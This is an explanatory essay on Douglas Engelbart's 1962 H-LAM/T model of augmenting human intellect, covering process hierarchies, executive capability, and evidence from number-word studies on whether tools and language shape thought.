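# Engelbart's H-LAM/T model: the human, language, artifacts, methodology and training as one system

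## What Engelbart proposed in 1962

The H-LAM/T model describes how people solve problems that are too complex for the unaided mind. Douglas Engelbart set it out in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote for the US Air Force as an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. The name stands for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". Engelbart regarded these as parts of one system, which he proposed to redesign as an engineer would, instead of working on the person or the machine separately. He is now best known for the computer mouse and the interactive system that his group later built at SRI, but the model came before both. In a paper on the history of the workstation, Engelbart (1986) traced most of what was distinctive in the later work to the model.

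On the first page of the 1962 report, Engelbart wrote that population and economic output were growing considerably, but that the complexity of human problems was growing faster still, and that solutions were becoming more urgent as human activity sped up and spread across the globe. He recalled having this idea in early 1951, when he imagined multiplying a number for a problem's complexity by a number for its urgency to get its difficulty. He decided that difficulty in this sense was rising faster than "our ability to cope". He gave no figures to support this premise, and a reader may doubt that anyone could. His case for research does not depend on it, though. In the report's conclusions, on page 131, he also argued that the ability to solve problems is possibly a society's most important resource, because a society needs it to develop and use all the others.

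Engelbart was an electrical engineer who had worked as an electronics technician during the Second World War. In 1951 he was working at the Ames laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA. Remembering the radar screens he used to service, he pictured himself at a large display console, working in ways that changed as he watched. He took a doctorate at Berkeley and joined SRI in 1957, where he had trouble explaining what he wanted to do. He recalled that specialists in each established field translated the idea into their own terms and saw little in it. After he described the personal use of computers to a meeting of documentation specialists in 1960, one reviewer thought he was discussing yet another personal retrieval system. A RAND Corporation report by J. L. Kennedy and G. H. Putt explained his difficulty and suggested a solution. It argued that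 research outside the existing disciplines has no conceptual framework of its own, and that somebody has to construct one before the research proper begins.

The 1962 report is that framework. SRI and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research sponsored it jointly. In 1986 Engelbart remembered a small Air Force grant "by 1959", but his summary proposal for the research, *Program On Human Effectiveness* (Engelbart, 1961), dated the Air Force's help from March 1961, under the same contract number as the 1962 report. There may have been an earlier grant, or he may have misremembered. MouseSite's *Engelbart Papers*, an annotated list of his documents at Stanford, includes a December 1960 paper with "Search for a Framework" in its title, so the search began before March 1961. In the 1961 proposal, he asked for eight to ten professionals, $300,000 to $500,000 for a computer and display equipment,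 and a yearly budget rising to between $400,000 and $600,000 within three years.

The report argues for a program of research rather than presenting findings. Engelbart's main hypothesis, summarized on page 129, is that an engineering-like approach to the changeable parts of the system can significantly improve a person's intellectual effectiveness. His only measured support for this was a small demonstration in which he tied a pencil to a brick and compared the handwriting with ordinary writing and typing. On page 3 he saw "no particular reason not to expect" gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailboats, but the absence of known obstacles is not evidence that the gains will come. Elsewhere he was more careful, calling the framework "still rudimentary". In a condensed version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart,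 1963), he warned readers against taking it for "a collection of factual statements". More than twenty years later he acknowledged that many people found it too general and vague to use.

### The definition of augmenting

On page 1, Engelbart defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to tackle a complex problem, to understand it as well as "his particular needs" require, and to find solutions. He listed six kinds of increase: faster comprehension, better comprehension, a useful degree of comprehension in a situation that had previously been too complex, faster solutions, better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble.

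Three of the six items concern comprehension, and these were a recent addition. In his December 1961 proposal, Engelbart named comprehension among the abilities he cared about, but he described more effective problem solving only as solving problems that were once too hard, solving problems in less time, or finding better solutions in the same time. Under the October 1962 definition, understanding a situation better counted as a gain even if the person had not yet solved anything. Engelbart described the increase as "a mixture" of the six items but gave them no weights, so it is unclear what he would have said of a tool that brought solutions faster but left its user understanding less.

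The wording also ties comprehension to a purpose. A builder and a client need to understand different things about the same house, and neither needs to understand everything. Engelbart had in mind the professional problems of diplomats, executives, scientists, attorneys and designers, whether they last twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted a whole way of working, rather than "isolated clever tricks" for particular situations, in which hunches and trial and error would coexist with formal methods and electronic equipment.

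Engelbart illustrated his proposal with a scene, on pages 4 to 6, that he labeled as fiction. An architect sits at a display screen about three feet on a side, with a small keyboard, a pointer and a computer that Engelbart called his "clerk". The screen shows a steep hillside site in perspective. The architect marks two points and reads off the distance and elevation between them, tries out an excavation, then specifies a six-inch slab floor and twelve-inch concrete walls and adjusts the result. He also keeps lists of specifications and considerations, which grow into an interlinked structure representing the thought behind the design. When he wonders whether sun glare could blind a passing driver, the clerk calculates that one window will throw a strong reflection onto the road for half an hour early on midsummer mornings. He follows the future occupants through their day to see how doors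 swing and where people will crowd. At the end he can store the building and its "thought structure" together on a tape, so that another architect, a builder or the client can explore the design and attach notes to it. Throughout the scene, the architect asks the questions and makes every decision, while the clerk does much of the calculating and drawing.

### Four means and a slash

The architect's screen is only one of the things that make him effective. Engelbart called everything that extends a person's basic abilities to sense, think and move "augmentation means", and on page 9 he sorted them into four classes. Paying the household bills illustrates all four.

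Artifacts are physical objects designed for comfort, for handling things or materials, or for handling symbols. The householder's chair and pocket calculator are both artifacts. Language, in Engelbart's sense, covers the concepts into which a person divides his picture of the world and the symbols he attaches to them. It includes mathematical notation and diagrams as well as spoken languages. The word "overdue", for example, lets the householder think about some of the bills as a group. Methodology is the methods, procedures and strategies a person uses to organize work toward a goal, such as sorting the bills by date and paying from the top of the pile. Training is the conditioning that makes a person skilled enough with the other three for them to work in practice. It includes the years of school arithmetic that let the householder notice when a total looks wrong.

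The slash in H-LAM/T sets training apart from language, artifacts and methodology because training enables a person to use the other three. Engelbart included training when he listed four means of augmentation on page 9, but on page 15 he called language, artifacts and methodology "these three augmentation means". To illustrate the role of training, he described a person who has the same senses, muscles and mental powers as anyone else but has grown up in a culture without cars. This person cannot drive through traffic, even if given the keys, but can learn to through a course of instruction in which each step depends on the one before. Engelbart thought the steps were needed because the human mind learns and acts only in small steps.

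In Engelbart's model, someone who buys a better machine but keeps their old habits has changed only the artifacts, one of the system's five parts. Engelbart expected the quickest gains to come from combining a computer and display with new methods of thinking and working that would let people make use of them, and his research plan provided for both.

### Where the intelligence is

The rest of the model depends on two claims. The first is that augmentation is not new. Engelbart wrote on page 15 that individuals who operate effectively in our culture "have already been considerably 'augmented.'" Writing a letter with a pencil is what he called a composite process, in which a person carries out some steps and an artifact carries out others. On this view, the computer joins a system that everyone has been part of since childhood, and the researcher's task is to redesign that working system.

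Everyone is augmented in Engelbart's sense, since the category includes chairs, grammar and filing habits. He used the term to compare one arrangement with another, and it works well enough for that. In the example of the brick on the pencil, the hand and the words stay the same and only one artifact changes. Engelbart still had to show that there was much room for improvement. He suspected there was, because he thought native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited a person's effectiveness at the time. This was a judgment, and he said himself that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of the whole system, so anyone who wanted to improve it would have to experiment.

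The second claim, on page 19, is that when such means amplify a person's intelligence, the amplified intelligence belongs to the resulting H-LAM/T system. Engelbart argued for this on pages 17 and 18 with the example of a computer doing a sophisticated job. A programmer can break the job down into statements in a programming language, those into smaller functions, and those into basic machine commands. A machine designer, a logic designer and a circuit engineer can continue down to transistors and resistors, and physicists can go further until their explanations run out. No one finds a part that is intelligent at any level. Engelbart inferred that intelligence depends on organization, and he borrowed from biology the word "synergism" for parts whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. He supposed that human intelligence comes from nerve cells in the same way, and that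 language, artifacts and methods add further layers to what evolution built. In this broad sense, he added, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries.

The final step is weaker than the earlier ones. Organization may well explain how a computer or a brain comes to act intelligently, but it does not establish where the boundary of the intelligent thing lies. One could accept all of Engelbart's layers and still say that the architect has the intelligence and the clerk is a very good instrument. Engelbart needed only the more modest claim that performance depends on the whole arrangement, so changing the arrangement can improve performance without changing the person's native ability. He said explicitly that he was not proposing to increase native intelligence. His practical reason, given in the 1961 proposal, was that people owe their effectiveness partly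 to native intelligence and partly to tools, methods and strategies, and that the latter "may be directly modified".

Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He reported that during the study people had jokingly suggested several times that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier". He objected because the phrase suggested making people cleverer, and he thought the only hope lay in better matching existing human intelligence to the problems at hand. The argument about organization changed his mind. If intelligence comes from the way parts work together, then a person with well-organized means forms a system that shows more intelligence than the person could alone, and "amplification" describes that fairly.

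Ashby had meant something different by intelligence amplification. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), which Engelbart cites, began from a similar alarm, that "we have built a civilization beyond our understanding", but it treated intelligence as the power to select the right answer from a set of possible ones. In Ashby's example, a man who needs a plumber knows two and picks one, a choice worth one bit of information. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection worth 15.6 bits. Much as a stoker with a shovel keeps a factory's wheels turning, the man's small selection has set off a much larger one.

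Ashby wanted to build a machine that would do the same for social and economic problems. Its designers would specify the conditions they wanted, for instance fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and connect the machine to the economy. The machine would then reject one state after another until it reached a stable one that met the conditions. In principle, its power of selection could exceed that of its builders, and Ashby made the same point about regulators in his book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He admitted that a working amplifier was still a long way off. His design required people to specify the conditions but not to understand how the machine met them.

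Engelbart kept Ashby's word, but in his version language, artifacts, methodology and training amplify the intelligence of a person who keeps working with them throughout. He credited the amplified intelligence to the system but placed comprehension in the person, writing on page 15 that the system continuously solves problems and works at "developing comprehension within the individual", and that human motivation, purpose and will govern both activities.

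## How the model builds a capability out of human and machine steps

Engelbart believed that people learn and act only in small steps, yet solve problems far larger than any one step. On page 10 of the 1962 report, he credited this to the augmentation means, which break a large problem down so that a person can "walk through it with his little steps". He called the organization of the steps a process hierarchy.

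One of Engelbart's examples was writing a single letter of the alphabet. Several muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, and the strokes and a plan for the letter make up the process of writing it. Much higher in the hierarchy, a person who writes prose uses planning, composing and dictating as sub-processes, and the writing may itself be a sub-process of organizing a committee or changing a policy. Engelbart saw no point in looking for the lowest level, although one can always ask what a step consists of. He could not tell whether the processes that seem indivisible really are, or whether people don't understand them well enough to divide them further.

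### The repertoire hierarchy

People build up a repertoire of things they can do, then select from it and adapt what they select to each new task. Engelbart compared the repertoire to a mechanic's tool kit because an intellectual worker, like a mechanic, has to know what the tools can do and have good methods for using them. The repertoire forms a hierarchy because higher capabilities consist of lower ones. Engelbart also called it "inter-knit" because quite different activities share many of their parts. Someone who is good at planning, for example, can use that ability in a letter, a budget or a house move. He later applied a similar idea to whole organizations in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992), where he wrote of the massive changes they would need throughout their "capability infrastructures".

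Every branch of the hierarchy ends in what Engelbart called basic capabilities. In his test for these, on pages 29 and 30, the researcher asks whether the means under consideration could usefully change a given capability. If they could, the capability is not basic, and the researcher breaks it down further. For example, moving a finger quickly and accurately is not basic, because practice improves it. The distance the finger can extend is basic, because muscle, tendon and bone set the limit. The bodily processes by which practice builds strength and coordination may also be basic.

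Which capabilities count as basic therefore depends on the project. One project might rule out long retraining or anything that requires undignified behavior. Another might allow years of special training, very expensive equipment or even special drugs, and would then have to accept fewer capabilities as given. Engelbart thought that a thorough redesign of the system would need an inventory of basic human and machine capabilities, including those that nobody had yet put to use, but he did not attempt one himself.

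### Human, artifact and composite processes

On page 11, Engelbart sorted the processes in a person's repertoire by where they happen. An explicit-human process happens entirely inside the person's skin, as when the householder from the earlier example estimates in their head what two bills come to. An explicit-artifact process happens in an artifact without human intervention, as when the calculator works out the sum after the householder presses the equals key. A composite process combines the two, as when the householder uses the calculator to add up the bills.

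The householder's mental estimate uses no artifact, but it relies on number words and a method learned at school, so it is still augmented by language, methodology and training. Engelbart therefore assumed that the H-LAM/T system performs the process in every category. He also thought that nearly everything a person expects to do in a day's work is composite, because it involves writing, sketching or rearranging something outside the head.

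Engelbart drew the system as two domains, one for the human and one for the artifacts. The human and the artifacts are the only physical components, so any composite process must eventually break down into steps that belong to one domain or the other. Language and methodology have no domain of their own, but they shape what happens in both. The person and the artifact exchange energy across the interface between the domains, and much of that energy serves only to convey information. Engineers already used the term "man-machine interface" when the artifact was a complex machine, but Engelbart pointed out that such a boundary had existed ever since people began using artifacts (pp. 20–21).

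Exchange across the interface occurs when a human process couples to an artifact process. In Engelbart's typewriter example, the typist's fingers move the key linkages. Both motions serve mainly to connect two more significant processes, the thinking that directs the typist to type a particular word and the mechanism that prints it. The typist does not need to know how the linkages work.

The outside world can also exchange energy with the system through either the person or the artifact. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and turns on the heating without its owner noticing. Engelbart mentioned these exchanges briefly but set them aside because his study was about the processes inside the system that help a person understand things and pursue their goals.

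### Writing a memo

Engelbart worked through the writing of an important memo on pages 11 and 12. The word "memorandum" stands for a concept, a formal package of information that goes to a set of people for a certain kind of consideration, and this concept belongs to the system's language. So do the concepts of the individual sub-processes, which the writer has to be able to remember and think about. The way the writer organizes the sub-processes belongs to the system's methodology. Engelbart listed five of them and suggested how they might divide between person and artifact:

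| Sub-process | Short, simple memo | Long, complex memo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Explicit-human | Composite |
| Developing subject matter | Explicit-human | Composite |
| Composing text | Explicit-human | Composite |
| Producing hard copy | Composite | Composite |
| Distributing | Composite | Composite |

A writer can work out a memo of a paragraph or so entirely in their head before using any artifact. For a long memo, the writer will probably want at least pencil and paper from the start, and may go through several drafts and revised plans. Whether planning is a human process or a composite of human and artifact steps therefore depends on whether the writer can do it all in their head.

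Someone who could do all five things would still have to do them in a suitable order and at the right time. Engelbart counted this as a further capability, the executive capability. (He called it "a seventh", although he had listed only five, and repeated the number in the 1963 version.) For a short memo it may be little more than a habit. The writer of a long memo may have to recognize that a paragraph is weak because a fact is missing, go back to developing the subject matter, change the plan as a result, and at some point decide that another draft is not worth the time.

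Engelbart's list of the sources of executive capability includes strategy and learned method, but also prejudice, intuition and "unconscious dictates". A person exercises this capability in executive processes, which consist of activities such as planning, selecting and supervising. Engelbart wrote that these processes embody all of the system's methodology.

Planning appears twice in the example, as part of writing the memo and as part of organizing the writing. Engelbart did not explain the difference. He may have meant that deciding what the memo will cover is separate from deciding how to get it written. But the writer of a long memo is likely to do both on the same sheet of paper, so doing the work and directing it are less distinct than his terms suggest.

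### Directing the work at every level

On page 40, Engelbart extended the distinction to every capability in the hierarchy. Each has "direct-contributive" parts, which do the work, and executive parts, which now include comprehending the situation as well as planning and directing. When a telephone rings, picking up the receiver and saying hello are direct-contributive, while realizing what the ringing calls for and directing the two actions in turn are executive.

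The executive part grows as the task gets more complex. When a practiced writer writes a word in pencil, both parts run automatically. To call somebody, a person has to think about why the call is necessary, look up the number and consciously direct the dialing. A more complex job may need a written checklist because nobody could keep all the steps in their head. For the most complex jobs, Engelbart wrote, it may take months of work to understand the situation before anyone can begin to plan.

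A person also works at many levels at once. Engelbart imagined someone telephoning to arrange a committee meeting, which is part of settling a budget policy, which is part of estimating how many staff an organization needs. The caller is responsible for all of these tasks and has to track the progress of each, notice when a goal should change, and keep records. Engelbart observed that people in demanding professions had received explicit training in very few of these roles.

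On page 42, Engelbart pictured the hierarchy as a network of contractors to show how much effort goes into directing the work. Each capability is an independent contractor who plans a job, writes the specifications, subcontracts the work and supervises the subcontractors. The subcontractors do the same, down to those at the bottom, who do the "production work". If the production workers knew what to do and when to do it without being told, removing everyone above them would make no noticeable difference. They don't, so the superstructure is necessary, but Engelbart remarked that "even a necessary superstructure is a burden".

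In a building firm, a manager's office work does not use up a bricklayer's skill. To make the comparison closer to intellectual work, Engelbart supposed that production also consists of comprehending things and solving problems, and that the whole network has only a limited amount of talent for such work, so any talent used for supervision is unavailable for production. Finally, he supposed that a single individual, in the position of the human in an H-LAM/T system, does the thinking, planning, supervising and record keeping for every contractor, dividing their attention among them.

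Trial and error adds to the burden of directing the work. In a complex situation, plans change as people understand it better, and every contractor affected by a change has to study the situation again, revise the plans and specifications, and update the records. Engelbart called this "a terrific additional burden" but thought it worth bearing because the freedom to change course matters so much to what the system can achieve. He also thought that understanding a complex process and planning it well may be harder than carrying it out (p. 44). He therefore expected significant gains from a computer even if it helped only with the executive processes, since people would have more time and thought for everything else.

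### The arithmetic of supervision

Engelbart gave no figures for this burden, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of its size. Suppose that every supervisor in a hierarchy of *N* positions directs *n* others. Everyone except the person at the top has exactly one supervisor, so there are (*N* − 1)/*n* supervisors. In all but very small hierarchies, that is about 1/*n* of all positions. If *n* is 5 and there are three levels of supervisors, then 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 supervisors direct 125 workers at the bottom, and supervisors hold 31 of the 156 positions, or about 20%. If *n* is 3, the share is about 33%. One person who filled all the positions and gave each the same amount of time would spend about a fifth of the day directing the work in the first case and a third in the second.

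The share falls as *n* rises, so it helps to have each supervisor direct more others, but only as long as the supervisor can keep up. A person who needs 15 minutes to understand and check the result of each delegated task can handle at most 32 tasks in an eight-hour day, however quickly the tasks are carried out. If each task would take the person an hour unaided, they could do eight a day alone, so delegation can at most quadruple their output. If each would take only ten minutes, they lose time by delegating, because checking takes longer than doing the task. Choosing and explaining the tasks also takes time, and spending two hours a day on that would reduce the 32 tasks to 24.

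Suppose now that 64 results arrive each day. The person can spend seven and a half minutes on each and understand them less well, check half and accept the others unseen, or keep to 15 minutes each and let a backlog grow by 32 results a day. They can also pass some of the checking to an assistant or an AI agent, but this adds a contractor to the superstructure, and somebody then has to check that contractor's work or take it on trust. Letting the backlog grow delays the work, while the other choices keep it moving but leave the person understanding a smaller part of what the system is doing.

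This need not be a loss, because Engelbart's definition of augmentation requires only comprehension that suits a person's "particular needs", and nobody needs to study 64 address labels one by one. A programmer reviewing AI-written code may need to look much more closely. But somebody has to decide which results deserve attention, which is also an executive task.

The checking time can also change. If a clearer presentation of the results cut it from 15 minutes to five, the same person could check 96 tasks a day. Engelbart placed much of his hope in such improvements. On page 44 he argued that people would need fast and flexible ways to handle the diagrams, lists and text they use to direct their work. With the means available in 1962, changing such material often took so much effort that "one settles for inflexibility".

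### Compound effects

People check things at many levels of Engelbart's hierarchy, and quicker checking helps at all of them. On pages 45 and 46, he explained that anything affecting how a person carries out processes in general will have "a highly compounded total effect" on the system's performance, because a single high-level process involves many processes at many levels.

Engelbart thought that designers who wanted the greatest effectiveness would have to develop basic mental powers, such as memory and pattern perception, as fully as possible through training, mental tricks, better language and new methods. He also wanted to fit the augmentation means to each person. The existing means had evolved among large populations, and individuals could vary them only a little.

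Engelbart wrote in his 1962 report that artifacts then played an explicit part only in lower-order capabilities, whereas a computer could help directly at many levels. He contrasted this with the common idea that a computer would just help people do what they already did. In 1963, he wrote more specifically that he expected the computer to work on the symbols people use in their executive roles "at all the higher levels".

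Engelbart's remaining example was unconscious and irrational mental processes, which could do harm as well as good. He believed clinical psychology had shown that these processes prompt much of what people do, and that most people can produce a satisfying justification for any challenged action. He thought researchers might have to accommodate this problem as well as they could in the early stages, without solving it.

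Whether an effect compounds depends on how the steps combine and on what one measures. If a person does every step in 10% less time, the whole job also takes 10% less time, so nothing has compounded. Gains in reliability can compound. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, the steps fail independently, and nobody catches the errors. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% raises that of the job to about 82%. Engelbart did not make this distinction, but he did relate compounding to another mechanism, in which a change at one level, such as a better writing machine, leads people to reorganize the levels above and below it.

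Engelbart gave no way to measure these effects. Predicting how a better memory would change someone's work requires knowing how many of their processes rely on memory and how much each would improve, and he supplied neither. He acknowledged on page 16 that no existing theory could evaluate the whole system, and that limit applies here too. The model gives reason to expect that a better memory and a faster display would both have effects at many levels, but no way to work out which would help more.

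## Language and the handling of symbols outside the head

Many of the processes in Engelbart's hierarchy consist of handling symbols, such as the words of a memo or the figures on a bill. Engelbart used "language" to mean both symbols and concepts. He explained that a concept is a tool the mind can use, and that a symbol gives the mind a "handle" by which to grasp it (p. 34). Someone who writes "rent" in a household budget doesn't have to think about leases and landlords each time, because they know they can recall the details when they need them.

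Concepts and symbols can change separately. The numerals 27 and XXVII stand for the same number, but long multiplication is much easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman. Physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "indivisible", after they learned to split atoms. Engelbart hoped to improve both concepts and symbols. He wrote that a natural language gives its speakers a ready-made structure of concepts, and a basic hypothesis of his study was that people could develop better structures.

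Such a broad definition makes it hard to test whether language affects thought. If concepts belong to language, and thinking means handling concepts, then any change in language is a change in thought by definition. The claim becomes testable only if "language" means words and other symbols, because a researcher can then ask whether people who have no word for something can still think about it.

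### Four ways of handling concepts and symbols

On pages 21 to 26, Engelbart described four stages in the development of people's intellectual capabilities. He presented them as history in 1962, but in the 1963 version he called the progression "not necessarily historical". The stages are better understood as layers, since people who learn to write still think both with and without words.

Engelbart called the stage in which people think without symbols concept manipulation. For example, someone letting a door swing shut suddenly pictures a person behind them carrying hot coffee and sticky pastries, and throws an arm back to stop the door. Engelbart thought that people with only this ability could probably build primitive shelters, plan hunts and wars, play games and make practical jokes. He added that humans are still at the same stage of biological evolution, so all later development has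 come from sources other than biological evolution.

Symbol manipulation begins when people represent concepts in their minds with symbols. In Engelbart's example, a shepherd with 27 sheep can remember the number and count the flock now and then. Without numbers, the shepherd would have to remember what every sheep looks like and, whenever the flock seemed small, picture each one and check that it was there. The number saves a great deal of effort because it leaves out what each sheep looks like, so the shepherd can tell that a sheep is missing but not which one. Engelbart set aside the use of symbols for communication here to show their value to someone thinking alone.

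In manual external symbol manipulation, people move some of their work with symbols outside their heads, using a stick and sand or pencil, paper and eraser. The marks supplement memory and the ability to visualize. In slides on Engelbart's report, Nielsen (2015) gave the example of 427 × 784, which is hard for an unaided person and easy with pencil and paper. The usual written method breaks the problem into 427 × 4 = 1,708, 427 × 80 = 34,160 and 427 × 700 = 298,900, which add up to 334,768. Because each result is written down, the person doesn't have to remember it while working out the next.

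Engelbart proposed automated external symbol manipulation as the next stage. A computer would arrange symbols before a person's eyes, move, store and recall them, and transform them by very complex rules, responding quickly to very little input. The most advanced version he could then imagine had a three-dimensional color display. He also expected the computer to make new concepts possible, but thought nobody could predict them, just as people who had never drawn or written could not have predicted the bar graph, long division or the card file.

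### The Whorfian hypothesis and Engelbart's version

Engelbart took the idea that language shapes thought from the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf and from Alfred Korzybski, the founder of the general semantics movement. They argued that when a language has no words for a concept, its speakers have difficulty expressing it and are less likely to learn much about it. On page 24, Engelbart stated the Whorfian hypothesis as the claim that the structure of a culture's language limits that culture's view of the world.

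Engelbart considered the objection that if people often need a concept that is hard to express, they will change the language to make it easier. He replied that research on self-organizing systems suggested that relationships among the parts of such a system can influence its evolution, so the state of a language probably affects what it becomes. He also argued that English had changed far less since Shakespeare than daily life had, apart from new words and new uses of old ones, and so was unlikely to be the best possible aid to thought. The argument about English is unconvincing, because new words are the kind of change the objection would lead one to expect. Engelbart's own definition of language also includes notation, which has changed enormously since Shakespeare, who died before anyone had written an equation in calculus or a modern chemical formula.

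Engelbart then proposed what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, that the means people use to control the handling of symbols outside the head directly affect how both a culture's language and its capacity for effective intellectual activity evolve. Unlike Whorf's hypothesis, which starts from language, Engelbart's starts from tools such as the pencil.

If both hypotheses are true, a tool can affect thought directly or by changing the language in which people think. In long division, paper helps directly by holding the intermediate figures. But people who often divide numbers also want a word for what is left over, and once they have "remainder" they can think about remainders without paper. Only the indirect effect, through language, depends on Whorf's hypothesis. If he was wrong, a better display could still help people think, so Engelbart would still have a case for building it, but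 one less reason to expect large effects.

Engelbart assumed his hypothesis was true "for the sake of discussion", without claiming to have proved it, and looked for simple ways to explore its implications.

### The brick pencil and the pocket dictionary

Engelbart's group found it easier to make symbol handling worse than to make it better. Engelbart asked his readers to imagine creatures with brains as powerful as ours whose neatest writing tool was as unwieldy as a brick would be for us. His group simulated such a tool by tying a pencil to a brick. The illustration in his report compares four ways of producing the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." It took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick pencil. Writing larger with the brick pencil reduced the time to 42 seconds but used so much space that the writer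 had to finish on a separate sheet. Writing the passage twice with the brick tired an untrained hand and arm.

Engelbart fastened a pencil to a brick and considered how society would have developed if people had never had a better writing tool. He thought it would have developed differently, because commerce and government depend on records. The effort of calculating and writing out long arguments would have discouraged people from experimenting with new concepts, and they would probably have invented symbols that took less movement to write. He concluded that the demonstration gave "a little intuitive substantiation" to his hypothesis that the way people handle symbols outside the head affects their language and thinking.

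The group measured only writing speed. The report gives times for a single sentence, but not how many people wrote it or how much they had practiced. Nobody's vocabulary or reasoning changed during the demonstration, so the claims about commerce and concepts are conjecture, though plausible.

The demonstration also can't show how much a better tool would help. Suppose a writer needs 60 seconds to think of a sentence and then writes it down at the speeds Engelbart recorded. The sentence takes 80 seconds with an ordinary pencil and 125 seconds with the brick, an increase of 56%. The typewriter is nearly three times as fast as the pencil, but it only reduces the total to 67 seconds, a saving of 16%. Although a slow enough tool can cause any amount of delay, a faster one can save no more than the time spent writing with the old one, unless people also change how they compose.

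The brick example explained the idea well. Ted Nelson, another computing pioneer, called it "a beautiful example" in a 1974 book that the web page *Doug Engelbart* quotes. Engelbart left the brick out of the corresponding passage of the 1963 version but kept a thought experiment about an improvement.

Engelbart imagined that technology had produced a cheap, portable look-up device a few generations earlier, with cartridges that publishers sold. One cartridge would hold the equivalent of an unabridged dictionary, and a practiced user could always bring up a one-paragraph definition in less than three seconds. He asked how this would have changed people's vocabulary, their willingness to explore other people's fields, education, and the running of organizations in which everyone could quickly check the rules, but he left these questions open. The Neo-Whorfian hypothesis doesn't settle them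 because it specifies neither the size nor the direction of the effects, so a test would need a more definite prediction. For example, people might use more unusual words because readers could look them up, or learn fewer because they could look them up themselves.

### Number words among the Pirahã

Researchers have made such predictions about numbers. In 2004, Peter Gordon reported that the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, had words only for roughly "one", "two" and "many", and made mistakes even when they had to lay out one object for each object in front of them. His results suggested a strong Whorfian claim that people without number words have no concept of exact quantity. A weaker claim is that number words help people remember and compare quantities.

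Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, first tested what Pirahã words for quantity mean. Six speakers described a set of spools of thread as it grew from one to ten, and four described a set as it shrank from ten to one. Speakers used *hói*, supposedly "one", only for a single spool in the growing set, but for as many as six in the shrinking set. The researchers concluded that *hói* is a relative term, more like "few", and that Pirahã has no word for any exact number, including one.

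They then asked 14 adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools. Nine of the 14 also did the task with the cup.

| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even line, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| In a line broken into irregular groups | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 (43%) |
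| One by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 (33%) |

In the harder tasks, the errors grew with the number of spools, as they do when people estimate instead of counting. But participants succeeded with parallel lines, which counts against the strong claim. They understood that one balloon too many or too few was wrong, although they had no word for "one". Frank and his coauthors suspected that Gordon's participants had failed this task because his batteries could roll on the uneven surface. However, a person can match two lines by placing one balloon beside each spool, without knowing the total. The results therefore support the weaker claim, and Frank and his coauthors described number words as a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantities across time and space.

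Pirahã speakers differ from English speakers in much more than their vocabulary. To separate the effect of words from that of culture, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, gave the same tasks to 35 English speakers in Boston, who repeated a radio news broadcast aloud to keep them from using number words. The participants still matched parallel lines almost perfectly, but they made systematic errors on the cup task, and the pattern suggested that they, like the Pirahã, were estimating. In a further experiment, a spatial distraction impaired performance less than a verbal one of matched difficulty. This is good evidence that adults use words while keeping track of quantities, and estimate when they can't.

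However, the English speakers did much better than the Pirahã with the hidden line and the line pointing away from them. Words can't explain that part of the difference, because they were largely unavailable to both groups. The English speakers had probably found other strategies, which schooling or practice may have helped them develop.

### Critics of a strong effect

Some psychologists doubt that number words matter much. Brian Butterworth and colleagues compared English-speaking children in Australia with children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa and rarely or never used words for larger exact numbers. The groups did equally well. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, the Aboriginal children relied on spatial strategies and the English speakers on language, which suggests that words are one means among several. Frank and colleagues replied that the test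 was weak because even the English-speaking children solved fewer than half of problems like 3 + 1, so they were apparently not using exact numbers either.

In a 2022 study, Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi argued for a stronger effect than Frank found. They tested 30 people from the Tsimane', an indigenous group in Bolivia whose language can express large numbers but whose members differ in how far they can count. Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*. People who could count to about 20 and people who could reach 40 or more both did fairly well on simple matching. On harder tasks, people seemed to switch from exact matching to estimation once the quantity exceeded their highest count. Since everyone spoke the same language, differences between languages can't explain this. Pitt's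 team concluded, in a passage that the Association for Psychological Science quotes, that the count list "not only facilitates large exact number representations but also enables them".

This claim goes further than saying that words help, but it allows that people without them may have some idea of exactness. In an MIT article republished by Medical Xpress (2022), Gibson explained that people need some independent representation of numbers above about four, and that they could use fingers instead of words. A critic can also reverse the explanation, as in the objection Engelbart considered, and argue that people who often need exact numbers have a reason both to learn more number words and to practice using them. The Tsimane' comparison can't rule this out, because the researchers did not decide who learned to count further. The Boston experiment is less open to the objection, because the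 distraction impaired people who already had both the words and the practice.

### From tools to language and thought

Experiments on number words test the link Whorf proposed between language and thought. Engelbart's own claim was about tools, and the ways people count and calculate provide better evidence for it.

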